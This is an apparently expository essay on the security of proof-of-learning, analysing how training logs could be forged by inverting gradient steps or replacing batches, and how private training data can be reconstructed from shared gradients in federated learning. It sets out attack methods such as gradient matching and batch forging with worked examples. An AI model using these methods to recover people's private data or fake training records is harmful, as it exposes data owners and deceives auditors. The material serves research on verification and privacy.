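Sampling is safe only if the verifier can infer something about the other steps from the ones it checks. Fang and colleagues call a subset of the log representative if it contains at least one invalid step whenever the log does. Checking such a subset is as good as checking every step. They assume that every log has a representative subset smaller than itself. This is trivially true, since any invalid step in a log is a representative subset on its own. Finding a representative subset without replaying the whole run is difficult, and they list it as an open problem.

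They don't think choosing the largest updates solves it, because the rule is based on the size of each update separately and doesn't account for how the updates depend on one another. Neither this rule nor random sampling benefits from a gradient step being hard to invert.

### From hard inversion to costly forgery

Jia and colleagues divide the ways of building a log into two directions: backwards from W_T, and forwards from a new start with W_T as a guide. With the assumptions they leave implicit, their argument has six premises:

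1. Any log that passes verification is valid, meaning that each step is a real gradient step on the logged data, apart from hardware noise.
2. Someone who has W_T but no log must build a path either backwards from W_T or forwards from a start.
3. Undoing a gradient step costs at least as much as taking one.
4. Working backwards takes at least as many steps as honest training did before it reaches weights that pass as a random start.
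5. Knowing W_T does not make it any cheaper to train forwards to W_T, or to a copy that works about as well.
6. Choosing or inventing the training data does not make either direction cheaper.

If all six hold, a log that passes costs at least as much as honest training.

The difficulty of inverting a step supports only premise 3. If a gradient step were one-way in the strict sense, so that nobody could recover suitable earlier weights from later ones, premise 3 would hold by an enormous margin and premise 4 would no longer matter. Premise 5 would still be open, because a forger who trains forwards does not need to undo a step. Premise 6 depends on how easily a forger can find data to fit a chosen update.

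Fang and colleagues distinguish two tasks for verification. It must establish efficiently that a log consists of valid steps, and it must establish precedence by making a log take more computation to produce once the model exists than it did during training. Premise 1 concerns the verifier and belongs to the first task, while the other five premises bear on precedence. A tolerance that is too wide or a poor choice of steps to check can make the verifier fail at the first task, even if gradients are hard to invert.

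Premise 2 is the easiest to overlook. A forger can also write down a list of checkpoints without computing them in either direction. Such a log would almost certainly be invalid, so premise 2 holds only if premise 1 does.

None of the six has a proof. Chang and colleagues, who were not involved in the original work, write that the security of such schemes relies heavily on "intuitive conjectures and experimental observations". They add that attackers have used simple ideas to break schemes that at first seemed secure.

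## Recovering earlier weights from later ones

Step inversion means solving this equation for the earlier weights, W_(t−1):

W_(t−1) = W_t + η · ∇L_t(W_(t−1))

The equation for the earlier weights is implicit, meaning that they appear on both sides. An adversary who has only W_t can compute the gradient at W_t, multiply it by the learning rate η, and add the result to W_t, but this is ordinary gradient ascent and gives slightly wrong weights. For example, if the loss is W² and η is 0.1, the gradient is 2W, and a training step takes a weight of 1 to 0.8. Adding back η times the gradient at 0.8 gives 0.96 rather than 1.

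A deep network has one such equation for every weight, and all of them have to hold at once. For ResNet-20, the adversary has to solve about 270,000 equations in as many unknowns for each step they want to undo.

### The one-gradient bound

Checking a candidate for the earlier weights takes one gradient evaluation, so Jia and colleagues measure how hard inversion is by the number of gradient evaluations it needs per training step. The minimum is one, and a solver that needs five uses at least five times as much computation as training.

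The bound applies to a single step and doesn't set a minimum number of steps the adversary has to undo. An adversary who could use a learning rate ten times larger in reverse might need only a tenth as many steps. Jia and colleagues tried to rule this out by experiment. They conjecture, but don't prove, that inverting a whole training run by root-finding takes at least as much computation as training (Conjecture 1).

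An adversary can also come close to the bound, because the verifier accepts small errors. The guess of 0.96 took one gradient, no more computation than a training step. A real step from 0.96 leads to 0.768, which misses the target of 0.8 by 0.032, a fifth of the distance from 0.96 to 0.8. If the threshold δ exceeds this error, the verifier accepts the step.

### What the entropy theorems count

Jia and colleagues also compare the entropy of the two directions, in bits. In forward training, once the batches are fixed, hardware noise is the only unpredictable part of each step. Each step adds the same amount of entropy, so the total grows linearly with the number of steps. Because entropy is logarithmic, the number of likely paths grows exponentially.

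Their second theorem is about reverse training. Someone who knows W_t is unsure of W_(t−1) because of the noise, and also because several sets of earlier weights may lead to W_t. The theorem adds the two uncertainties together:

H(W_(t−1) | W_t) = H(z) + H(η · ∇L_t(W_(t−1)) | W_t)

H(A | B) is the entropy of A for someone who knows B, and z is the noise. By this measure, reverse training has at least as much entropy as forward training, and more unless W_t determines the gradient. Jia and colleagues suspect that many training paths pass through the same weights in a deep network, but they leave the proof to later work.

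The addition isn't valid in general, because the entropy of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the entropies. Suppose a step doubles a whole-number weight and then adds noise of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who knows the earlier weight has one bit of uncertainty about the later one, but someone who knows the later weight can work out the earlier one exactly. If the later weight is 7, for example, the noise was 1 and the earlier weight was 3. Gradient steps can spread weights apart like this near a peak of the loss.

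Even where the theorem holds, it mainly rules out recreating the owner's exact log. An adversary who will settle for any valid log benefits from having many predecessors, since each is an acceptable answer. Reverse entropy depends on how many answers exist, whereas one-wayness depends on how much work it takes to find one. A function that sends every input to 0 has the highest possible reverse entropy because nobody can tell which input was used, yet anyone can invert it in the cryptographic sense by naming any input. A function with exactly one pre-image for each output has no reverse entropy, but it may still be infeasible to invert.

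Jia and colleagues say on their poster that the higher entropy of inversion leads to larger verification errors. That doesn't follow either, because the verifier restarts from each logged checkpoint. The error depends on how accurately the adversary solved the steps between that checkpoint and the next, not on how many other solutions existed.

### The 2021 inversion experiments

To choose a solver, Jia and colleagues tried three on a very small model of the Iris dataset, a table of flower measurements. The Newton–Krylov method converged fastest. It replaces the equation near the current guess with a linear one, solves that equation approximately, and repeats the process from the solution.

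They then trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset for five epochs and inverted 50 steps from there. They repeated each experiment 35 times, with different learning rates and numbers of solver iterations. At learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error grew quickly after a few inverted steps, so the resulting logs were invalid. At every learning rate they tested, the solver needed at least roughly ten times as many gradient evaluations as training.

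Inverting 50 steps of the larger models also gave errors well above those of honest logs. The normalised l2 reproduction error was 0.048 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.001 for honest one-step checks on either model. A threshold of 0.01, or a hundredth of the reference distance, would reject both forgeries. But the published code's default threshold, an unnormalised distance of 10 meant for longer stretches, would accept both. The ResNet-20 error is a distance of about 3.4.

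In the last experiment, Jia and colleagues tested whether inversion leads back to believable initial weights. They trained each model for 50 steps, inverted 50 steps, and applied the initialisation test to the result. On CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.044, above the 0.01 level, but the minimum was about 10^(−28), and one failing layer is enough for rejection. On CIFAR-100, even the average was below 10^(−12).

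Suitable starting weights did exist, at least for the original batches, because the run had begun from them 50 steps earlier, but the solver didn't find them. This is evidence about one general-purpose solver used over 50 steps, while a full log for these models has 78,000. Jia and colleagues left making the solver more efficient to future work. Trust in SHA-256, by contrast, rests on years of attempts to break it.

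### Inversion by repeated guessing

A simpler method works if the learning rate is small enough for the shape of the loss. The adversary takes W_t as the first guess x_0 and improves it with

x_(j+1) = W_t + η · ∇L_t(x_j)

Each round computes the gradient at the latest guess but always adds it to W_t. If the guesses settle down, they have settled on a solution, because the two sides of the implicit equation then agree. With the loss W², η = 0.1 and W_t = 0.8, the rule becomes x_(j+1) = 0.8 + 0.2·x_j, and the guesses are

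0.8, 0.96, 0.992, 0.9984, …

They approach 1, the true earlier weight. The errors are 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016, each a fifth of the one before.

The method is called fixed-point iteration. Let M be the gradient's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number for which the gradients at any two points differ by at most M times the distance between them, and let q = η·M. If q is below 1, every W_t has exactly one predecessor, and the guesses are guaranteed to converge to it. In the example, M is 2 and q is 0.2.

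To see why there can't be two, suppose that a and b both lead to W_t. Subtracting one implicit equation from the other gives

a − b = η · (∇L_t(a) − ∇L_t(b))

The right-hand side is at most q times as long as a − b, so if q is below 1, a and b must be equal. By the same inequality, each round multiplies the error by at most q. With q = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the error about a thousandfold. The number of gradients needed grows only with the number of digits wanted, so a gradient step with q below 1 is not one-way.

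Kellman, Zhang and colleagues used this method in *Memory-efficient Learning for Large-scale Computational Imaging* (2020), a year before the proof-of-learning paper appeared. Their systems reconstruct an image through a long series of gradient steps, and training one normally requires keeping every intermediate image in memory. They kept only the last image and recovered the others by inverting the steps. Four to eight rounds per step were enough in practice. In one microscopy task, memory use fell from 5.69 to 0.062 gigabytes, while training took 1.7 times as long.

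Their unknowns were images, and the loss measured how well an image fitted the microscope's readings, so the task was easier than inverting the training of a deep network. They also faced two difficulties that affect a forger differently.

Rounding errors grow when training steps are run in reverse. A step that multiplies distances by 0.8 going forwards multiplies errors by 1.25 going backwards, or by about 70,000 over 50 steps. Kellman and colleagues needed to recover the original images, so they saved a checkpoint every 10 or 13 steps in the microscopy tasks. A forger doesn't need the original weights, because each forged step only has to lead to the next logged checkpoint. The steps remain valid even if they drift onto a different path.

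The other difficulty, which matters more to a forger, arises when gradient descent has fully converged. The gradient is then zero, so the method returns the weights it was given. This is a valid step, but it brings the forger no closer to random initial weights. Training in batches reduces this problem, since the gradient on a single batch is seldom zero even when the average gradient over all the data is.

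Research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model, uses the same equation. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes going back to an earlier state of the weights and training again from there without the unwanted data. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the method reconstructs one by undoing gradient steps. The earlier weights are the x that minimises

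‖x − W_t‖² / (2η) − L(x)

Setting the gradient of this expression to zero gives back the implicit equation. If η is below 1/M, the expression is convex, with a single valley, so ordinary gradient descent or Newton's method can find the bottom. The computation stays modest because the aim is to rewind only a small part of the run, whereas a forger has to rewind all of it. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extended the guarantees for rewinding to training in batches, including on the non-convex losses typical of deep networks.

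### Why real networks break the condition

The loss W² also shows what can happen when q is 1 or more:

| Learning rate | q | A step takes W to | Predecessors of W_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8·W | One, and the guesses converge to it |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Every number if W_t is 0, otherwise none |
| 1 | 2 | −W | One, but the guesses move away from it |

For the loss w², a gradient descent step with η = 0.5 sends every starting weight to 0, so the step has no inverse function. A forger whose final weight is 0 can therefore claim any starting weight without computing anything. With η = 1, the step turns a weight of 1 into −1. Fixed-point iteration from −1 gives −3, −7 and −15, moving away from the original weight, although changing the sign of −1 recovers it. A step is therefore not necessarily hard to invert when the guarantee of recovery fails.

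Deep networks usually train beyond the limit of q = 1. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. When they trained on all the data at every step, sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss fluctuated in the short term but fell overall. M is at least as large as the sharpness anywhere on the path, so q is at least 2. They found this in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models.

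Very small learning rates avoid the problem but need many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below 2/η throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, whereas 329 steps were enough at a learning rate of 0.16. Keeping q below 1 requires half the learning rate that 2/η allows, and so about 33,000 steps, a hundred times as many as at 0.16. This fits the LeNet5 experiments, in which inversion was accurate only at very low learning rates.

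A forger can log a lower learning rate than the owner used. If the sharpness at W_T is 2/η, using a quarter of the owner's learning rate lowers q to about 0.5 near W_T. Covering the same distance would then take about four times as many steps. At five rounds per step, the forgery would take about 20 times the computation of honest training. This assumes that the loss gets no sharper as the forger works backward from W_T, which nobody has tested for forged runs.

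Proof-of-learning logs usually record steps on batches, and Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness does not settle at a fixed level when training uses batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) attributes this to each step using the loss on its own batch, which has its own curvature. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) instead measured the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient. They found that the average of this curvature, which they call batch sharpness, settles at 2/η for a range of batch sizes and learning rates. In an experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) with 2/η at 200 and batches of 100, batch sharpness reached about 183, whereas guaranteed inversion would need it below 100.

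Large language models show similar behaviour. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) analysed checkpoints of open OLMo-2 language models with up to seven billion weights and found that sharpness kept rising during training. They also saw GPT-style models train at the edge of stability with AdamW, a common optimiser, though AdamW's limit has a different formula.

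These findings rule out a general guarantee for repeated guessing on networks trained at normal speed, but they don't show that every method fails. At a sharpness of exactly 2/η, a step reverses small displacements in the sharpest direction and keeps their length, as in the example with η = 1, so it destroys no information in that direction. Newton–Krylov can handle such cases in principle, but it needs more gradients per step.

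### Reversing momentum exactly

A step with momentum is easier to undo than a plain one. The optimiser keeps its fading average of past gradients, with the sign reversed, as a velocity v and moves the weights along it:

v_t = γ · v_(t−1) − (1 − γ) · ∇L_t(W_(t−1))

W_t = W_(t−1) + η · v_t

The decay γ is a number below 1, often 0.9. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, ran these rules backwards. Someone who has both W_t and v_t can proceed as follows:

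1. Subtract η·v_t from W_t to get W_(t−1).
2. Compute the gradient at W_(t−1), which is now known.
3. Add (1 − γ) times that gradient to v_t and divide by γ to get v_(t−1).

There is a formula for inverting a momentum step if the velocity is available. It works at any sharpness and doesn't require solving an implicit equation. Each step takes exactly one gradient, the minimum in Jia and colleagues' bound. They are right that nobody knows such a formula for a plain gradient step in a deep network.

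Maclaurin and colleagues wanted to learn how settings such as the learning rate affect a finished model, so they had to work backward through the whole training run without storing it. Their reversal is exact in theory, but on a computer it "fails utterly". Each training step multiplies the velocity by γ, which loses its last digits. Reversing the step divides by γ, which magnifies the error by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 steps at γ = 0.9.

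Their remedy was to store the information each multiplication loses. For example, if a velocity is the whole number 127 and γ is 9/10, dividing by 10 gives 12 with remainder 7, and multiplying 12 by 9 gives 108. The reverse step divides 108 by 9 to get 12, multiplies by 10 to get 120, and adds the saved 7 to recover 127. Without the remainder, any whole number from 120 to 129 could have been the original.

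They packed these remainders tightly, using an average of about 0.15 bits per weight per step at γ = 0.9, roughly 1/200 of the space a 32-bit number takes. For ResNet-20's 78,000 steps, that would come to about 0.4 gigabytes. They expected the technique to extend to other optimisers with momentum, such as Adam, which AdamW is based on.

A thief who has stolen only the final weights lacks both the stored bits and the last velocity. Maclaurin and colleagues point out that training necessarily discards information, because ideally every starting point would lead to the same best weights, and nobody could then tell which one a run had used. This loss of information protects the owner's training path, but a forger can make up a velocity instead of recovering the real one.

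With the loss W², η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an honest trainer's first step takes the weight from 1 to 0.98 and the velocity from 0 to −0.2. A forger who knows only the final weight, 0.98, might claim a final velocity of −0.1. Working backwards from these values gives an earlier weight of 0.99 and velocity of about 0.109. Running the step forwards again gives exactly 0.98 and −0.1, so the forged step is valid.

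Any invented velocity works the same way. The forger can even choose a random start W_0, set the last velocity to (W_T − W_0)/η, and compute one gradient to find the velocity the run must have started with. This produces a one-step log that a verifier can reproduce perfectly. However, its starting velocity isn't zero, as an honest run's would be. The initialisation test covers only the weights, so a verifier also has to check the optimiser's starting state to detect the forgery.

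If the verifier does so, the forger must choose a final velocity that leads back to zero velocity and random-looking weights at the same step. Small errors in that choice grow with every backward step, for the same reason that rounding errors do. Momentum makes each step simple to undo, but the forger must still reach an acceptable starting point.

### How much protection a small ratio gives

A function is not one-way if an attacker can invert it with ten or even a thousand times the computation needed to evaluate it, because that is still well within polynomial time. Plain steps with q below 1 are therefore not one-way, and neither are momentum steps if the attacker has the velocity and any lost bits. Nobody has published an efficient method that always inverts plain steps at the edge of stability, nor has anyone given evidence that inverting them is cryptographically hard. A solver's failure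 on two kinds of image classifier falls far short of showing the average-case hardness that the definition requires.

Proof-of-learning can deter forgery even if inverting a training step takes only a few times as much computation as performing it. If a forger had to invert all 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run at four to eight gradient computations each, forging the log would take 312,000 to 624,000 gradient computations even if every inversion succeeded, compared with 78,000 to train the model honestly from scratch.

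Momentum allows a ratio of one, which removes that margin. A forger who reached an acceptable start in half as many steps as the owner would then do half the owner's work. The bound on a single step doesn't rule this out, so Conjecture 1 depends on the number of steps and on whether the backward path ever reaches weights that could pass for a random start.

The failed initialisation tests are the main evidence that undoing training steps doesn't lead back to a standard initialisation. Undoing steps tends to raise the loss, but weights with a high loss need not look random, and nothing in the inversion equation moves them towards a standard initialisation. An adversary would have to do that, for example by choosing or inventing the data for each step.

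## Recovering or replacing the data behind a gradient

Anyone who has the weights before and after a plain gradient step can compute the gradient by dividing the difference between them by the learning rate. In data inversion, an attacker then uses the weights and the gradient to look for the batch, which is equivalent to finding a pre-image of a hash. In data forging, the forger already has the batch and looks for a different one that gives the same step, which is equivalent to finding a second pre-image.

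Most research on data inversion concerns federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a model together by sending gradients, instead of data, to a central server. This keeps the data private only if the server can't recover it from the gradients.

### Recovering a single input

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies the inputs x by its weights w and adds a number c, called the bias, to get z = w·x + c. Let δ be the neuron's error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with z. The gradients are then

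gradient for w = δ · x

gradient for c = δ

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the input x. For example, the input (2, 3) with an error signal of 0.5 gives a weight gradient of (1, 1.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5, and dividing (1, 1.5) by 0.5 returns (2, 3). In *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, Wang, Lee and Lei (2023) trace this observation to Phong and colleagues in 2018.

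Later layers affect only δ, so the method works on the first layer of a network of any depth, as long as one neuron in that layer has a non-zero error signal. It takes one division per input number, which is far less computation than the gradient requires.

Three different examples could all give a gradient of −16 because the one-weight model had no bias. If the model also has a bias, currently 0, the bias gradient is −8 for (x = 2, y = 6), −16 for (x = 1, y = 9) and −4 for (x = 4, y = 6). Dividing the weight gradient, −16, by the bias gradient gives x, which differs for each example. The label y can then be calculated from x and the bias gradient. For the first example, −8 = 2·(2 − y), so y is 6.

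Other researchers have extended such formulas to convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. Wang and colleagues point out that these methods handle only one input at a time and may give more than one answer.

### Why batches are harder

The gradient for a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so dividing gives a mixture of the inputs:

(δ_1·x_1 + … + δ_b·x_b) / (δ_1 + … + δ_b)

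Here b is the number of examples in the batch. Suppose a batch contains the inputs (2, 3), with an error signal of 0.5, and (4, 1), with an error signal of 1.5. The average weight gradient is (3.5, 1.5) and the average bias gradient is 1, so an attacker who divides the first by the second gets (3.5, 1.5), which is neither input.

Each neuron has its own error signals, so it mixes the inputs in its own proportions, which can give the attacker enough information to separate them. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the attacker can recover that example exactly from the neuron's gradient. If the activation function (the function a neuron applies to z) is linear, however, every neuron gives the same weighted sum of the inputs, and Wang and colleagues show that an attacker can then recover only that sum.

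For ordinary networks, the usual approach is gradient matching:

1. Work out the labels, which often show in the gradient of the last layer.
2. Start with random numbers in place of the inputs.
3. Compute the gradient that this dummy batch would produce.
4. Measure its distance from the real gradient.
5. Adjust the dummy inputs to reduce the distance, and repeat from the third step.

The adjustment uses gradient descent on the data, with the weights held fixed. Many versions add a penalty for unnatural-looking images, such as those with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

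Wang and colleagues note that identifying a whole batch from its gradient requires at least as many equations as unknowns. If each input has d numbers and one label, a batch of b inputs has b·(d + 1) unknowns, and a model with M weights gives M equations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so the limit is 87 images. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with batches of 128, so the gradients from that run could not identify a batch of arbitrary real-valued inputs. Knowing that each pixel takes one of only 256 values could still narrow the possibilities.

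### Hard in the worst case, easy for random weights

Wang and colleagues state that gradient matching is NP-complete even for a single example. If P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can then solve every case. Yet the same paper gives an efficient algorithm that provably recovers whole batches, under these conditions:

- The network has two layers, and its hidden layer has at least about d neurons. Recovery becomes more accurate as the layer gets wider.
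- The hidden neurons' weights are random, and the output weights are all equal.
- The batch has at most about d^(1/4) examples. For 784-pixel images that is about 5, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.
- No input is a weighted sum of the others.
- The activation function is neither linear nor quadratic. Common ones such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid qualify.

The algorithm uses the gradient for the output weights. Up to a constant, its entry for hidden neuron j is

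g_j = r_1·σ(w_j · x_1) + … + r_b·σ(w_j · x_b)

where r_i is the network's error on example i, σ is the activation function and w_j is the neuron's weights. Each neuron thus measures the same examples from a different random direction. The algorithm multiplies each measurement by a cubic polynomial in w_j and averages over all the neurons. The result approximates a three-dimensional array of numbers, which is a weighted sum of one simple array per example. A flat table built in the same way would split into such parts in many ways, but the three-dimensional array splits in only one way, and each part reveals an input.

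For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues consider a malicious server that sets the early layers to pass the inputs through unchanged. They also consider random weights in sufficiently wide layers. Their main experiment recovered two inputs from a hidden layer of 5,000 neurons. According to their analysis, adding moderate random noise to the gradient does little to prevent recovery.

The two results are compatible because the NP-completeness result covers all weights, including some chosen to make the problem hard, while the algorithm needs random or specially chosen weights. If a network's first layer has biases, dividing that layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients recovers a single input, so the NP-completeness result doesn't mean that a single input is hard to recover from every network.

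The NP-completeness result doesn't establish one-wayness, because it concerns the worst case and a one-way function must be hard to invert on average. Training normally starts from random weights, and with those weights the algorithm succeeds on small batches. For large batches or trained weights, the evidence of hardness is that known methods fail. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of these failures come from the optimisation getting stuck, because a single gradient from a wide enough network can in principle identify the examples.

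### Recovery in practice

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, compared the main ways of recovering images from gradients:

| Method | Affected by batch size | Affected by architecture | What it recovers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Yes | Yes | The original images, at low quality | Nothing |
| Searching the inputs of an image generator | No | No | Similar images, at high quality | A trained generator |
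| Adjusting a generator's weights | Yes | Yes | The original images, at medium quality | A network with sigmoid activations |
| Training a separate model to invert gradients | Yes | Yes | The original images, at low quality | Extra data |
| Altering the shared model's architecture | No | No | The original images, at high quality | A malicious server |
| Altering the shared model's weights | No | Yes | The original images, at medium quality | A malicious server |

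They consider gradient matching the most practical threat because it requires nothing extra, but it recovers data poorly. It works less well with larger batches, higher resolution, several examples of the same class in a batch, and models that have trained for a while. Sending an update only after several local steps also makes recovery harder. Attacks that alter the model work better, but participants can detect this. When participants trained only a small set of added or selected weights, attackers recovered low-resolution images such as those in CIFAR-10 but failed on high-resolution ones from ImageNet.

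Guo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of gradient matching, which grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values per image. This is weaker evidence than their experiments because the bound is on the total distance over the whole batch, which would grow at that rate even if the error per pixel stayed the same. The proof also assumes that the matching problem is strongly convex, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it as non-convex.

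These findings matter for a prover who wants to share checkpoints but keep the data private. A log with a checkpoint after every step reveals the exact gradients, and the first steps, which start from random weights, are the easiest to attack. A log with a checkpoint every ten steps reveals only the combined effect of those steps, much like an update sent after several local steps. If data inversion were reliably hard, the checkpoints alone would not reveal the data.

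### Replacing the data in a genuine log

Data forging became a research topic because of laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. A company that has trained a model on someone's data may have to remove the data's influence from the model, and retraining without it takes a lot of computation. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, asked whether a proof-of-learning log could show that a company had retrained. Three of the four authors had also helped invent proof-of-learning.

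Researchers concluded that a training log cannot prove a model was trained without a particular example, because the company can keep the original checkpoints and change only the record of the data. The company replaces each recorded batch that contains the example with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same training step. The log then describes training on different data, even though the model hasn't changed.

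In their method, the forger finds such a batch by drawing many random batches from the remaining examples, computing the gradient step for each, and keeping the batch whose step lands closest to the next checkpoint. An example normally appears once per epoch, so in a 200-epoch run the forger has 200 steps to replace. At 200 candidates per step, this takes 40,000 gradient computations, about half the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run.

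Large batches make forging easier because averages over many examples tend to be alike. If σ² is the total variance of the step from a single example, the chance that a batch of b examples gives a step at least ε away from the mean step is at most σ²/(b·ε²). For any fixed ε, this bound goes to zero as b grows, so two large batches are likely to give nearly the same step. But the batches may have to be enormous. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.001, a batch needs 100 million examples to bring the bound down to 1%.

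In experiments with LeNet5 on MNIST, Thudi and colleagues reached errors of about 10^(−6) with batches of 1,000. When they drew replacements from 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below 10^(−4).

In a membership inference attack, an outsider studies a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular example was in its training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a company can dispute the result with a forged log in which the example never appears. Kong and colleagues cut the work of forging about a thousandfold by reusing forged batches for many examples. They report valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

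A forgery counted as valid if it produced a model close to the original and membership inference attacks gave the same results for both models. A proof-of-learning verifier instead tests the size of the error at each step.

Unusual examples are harder to replace. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a single-layer model, trained on one example at a time. The gradient is a multiple of the input, so if a corner pixel is bright in one image and black in all the others, only that image can change the pixel's weight. No other image can reproduce the step unless the model already fits the image with the bright corner perfectly.

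### When an exact match is impossible

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, obtained the opposite result from the same models and datasets. They proved that a checkpoint is unforgeable if it meets certain conditions that a computer can check efficiently. Every checkpoint they sampled met these conditions.

Baluta's thesis *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) defines forgery much more strictly. In its security game, the verifier trains a model and picks a random step. The adversary, who knows the whole run, has to name a different batch from the same training set that leads to exactly the same next weights, so even an error of 10^(−6) counts as a failure.

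Linear algebra provides a way to test whether a different batch could produce the same gradient step. Let G be a matrix whose columns are the gradients of all the training examples at one checkpoint. A batch can be written as a vector s, with a one for each example it includes and zeros elsewhere, and its gradient step is proportional to G·s. Two batches s and s′ of the same size give the same step only if G·(s − s′) = 0. If the columns of G are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, this can happen only when s and s′ are the same batch. LeNet5 has 61,706 weights and MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the columns can be independent. Duplicate images would break this condition.

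Baluta tested 25 checkpoints each for LeNet5 on MNIST and a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, and five for a small version of VGG on CIFAR-10. With numbers stored at a fixed precision of 26 bits, all 55 were unforgeable. For networks with millions of weights, checking each checkpoint took about 21 minutes on average. In a talk, Baluta called such a step "collision-resistant", but the adversary in the game starts with the original batch, so the game tests second pre-image resistance.

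Baluta argues that small errors matter because training amplifies them. Differences of 10^(−14), caused only by the order of additions, led to visibly different models after five epochs. This argument does not help a proof-of-learning verifier, who restarts from each logged checkpoint and has to catch the error before the next one.

### Forging errors and hardware noise

Because honest logs also contain errors, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the two. They trained four kinds of network, reran each step ten times, and recorded the largest distance from the logged weights. With standard 32-bit numbers, it never exceeded about 10^(−6). For LeNet on MNIST with batches of 100, they found:

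| Setting | Same type of GPU | Different type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 10^(−8) | 10^(−7) |
| Deterministic mode | 0 | 10^(−6) |

When the forger had to replace a whole batch, forging errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, for both 32-bit numbers and the standard 16-bit format. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, they were about 100 times the largest honest error.

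When the forger replaced only one example in a large batch, the error ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. It was smallest for examples the model already handled well, because their gradients are close to zero and so are those of many possible replacements. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the errors from some single replacements were indistinguishable from hardware noise. Replacing one example throughout a log is harder because the example appears in every epoch, including early ones when its gradient is often large.

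Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed verifier can detect the existing attacks, but the verifier has to know how much noise to expect. A verifier who measures noise of 10^(−8) on their own GPU and uses that as the threshold would reject a genuine log from another type of GPU, where the error can reach 10^(−6). Raising the threshold to 10^(−6) would accept forgeries as good as the best ones that Thudi and colleagues reported.

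Proof-of-learning's original settings were far looser. The default threshold of 10 in Jia and colleagues' code is ten million times the error of those forgeries. It was meant for longer stretches of training and other models, but even 100 forged steps would probably not accumulate enough error to exceed it.

### Inventing the replacement data

A forger who isn't limited to existing examples can look for a different example that gives exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues show that none exists for a fully connected network and a single example. If two inputs, each labelled with one class, give the same gradient, division shows that the inputs are the same, which implies that the labels are too. But the proof needs a non-zero error signal. In a network with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative values, two different inputs with the same label can both switch off every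 neuron in the first layer, which makes their gradients identical.

Larger batches make exact matches possible. Suppose a hidden neuron has weights (1, 1) and a batch has inputs (2, 3) and (4, 1), both with the same label. The neuron adds each input's two numbers and gets 5 both times, so both examples have the same error signal. If the inputs are replaced with (1, 4) and (5, 0), the neuron still gets 5 for each, and the inputs still add up to (6, 4), so the gradient is identical.

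In general, the forger adds a change to each input, subject to two requirements. The changes must not affect what any neuron in the first hidden layer computes, and, weighted by the error signals, they must cancel out across the batch. With d numbers per input, b examples and d1 neurons in the first hidden layer, there are d·b unknowns and d1·(d + b) linear equations. There are infinitely many solutions whenever

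d · b > d1 · (d + b)

For 784 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, a batch of 11 is enough, since 8,624 is more than 7,950. A batch of 10 is too small, since 7,840 is less than 7,940. With 100 hidden neurons, the batch needs 115 examples. If the first layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, the inequality never holds. This fits Wang and colleagues' result that small batches can be recovered from the gradients of wide networks, whereas many different batches can have the same gradient when the network is narrow and the batches are large.

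For logistic regression, Suliman and colleagues can even build a batch that produces a given gradient without knowing the original batch. They choose the error signals, solve a linear equation for the inputs, and then set the labels to produce those error signals. If inputs and labels can be any real numbers, this gradient function is not one-way, because inverting it only requires finding some batch that produces the same gradient.

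The invented batches matched the original gradients to within about 10^(−7), close to the level of hardware noise. But the method doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 255, and the labels may be arbitrary numbers instead of a single class. A verifier who checks the data's format would catch both problems.

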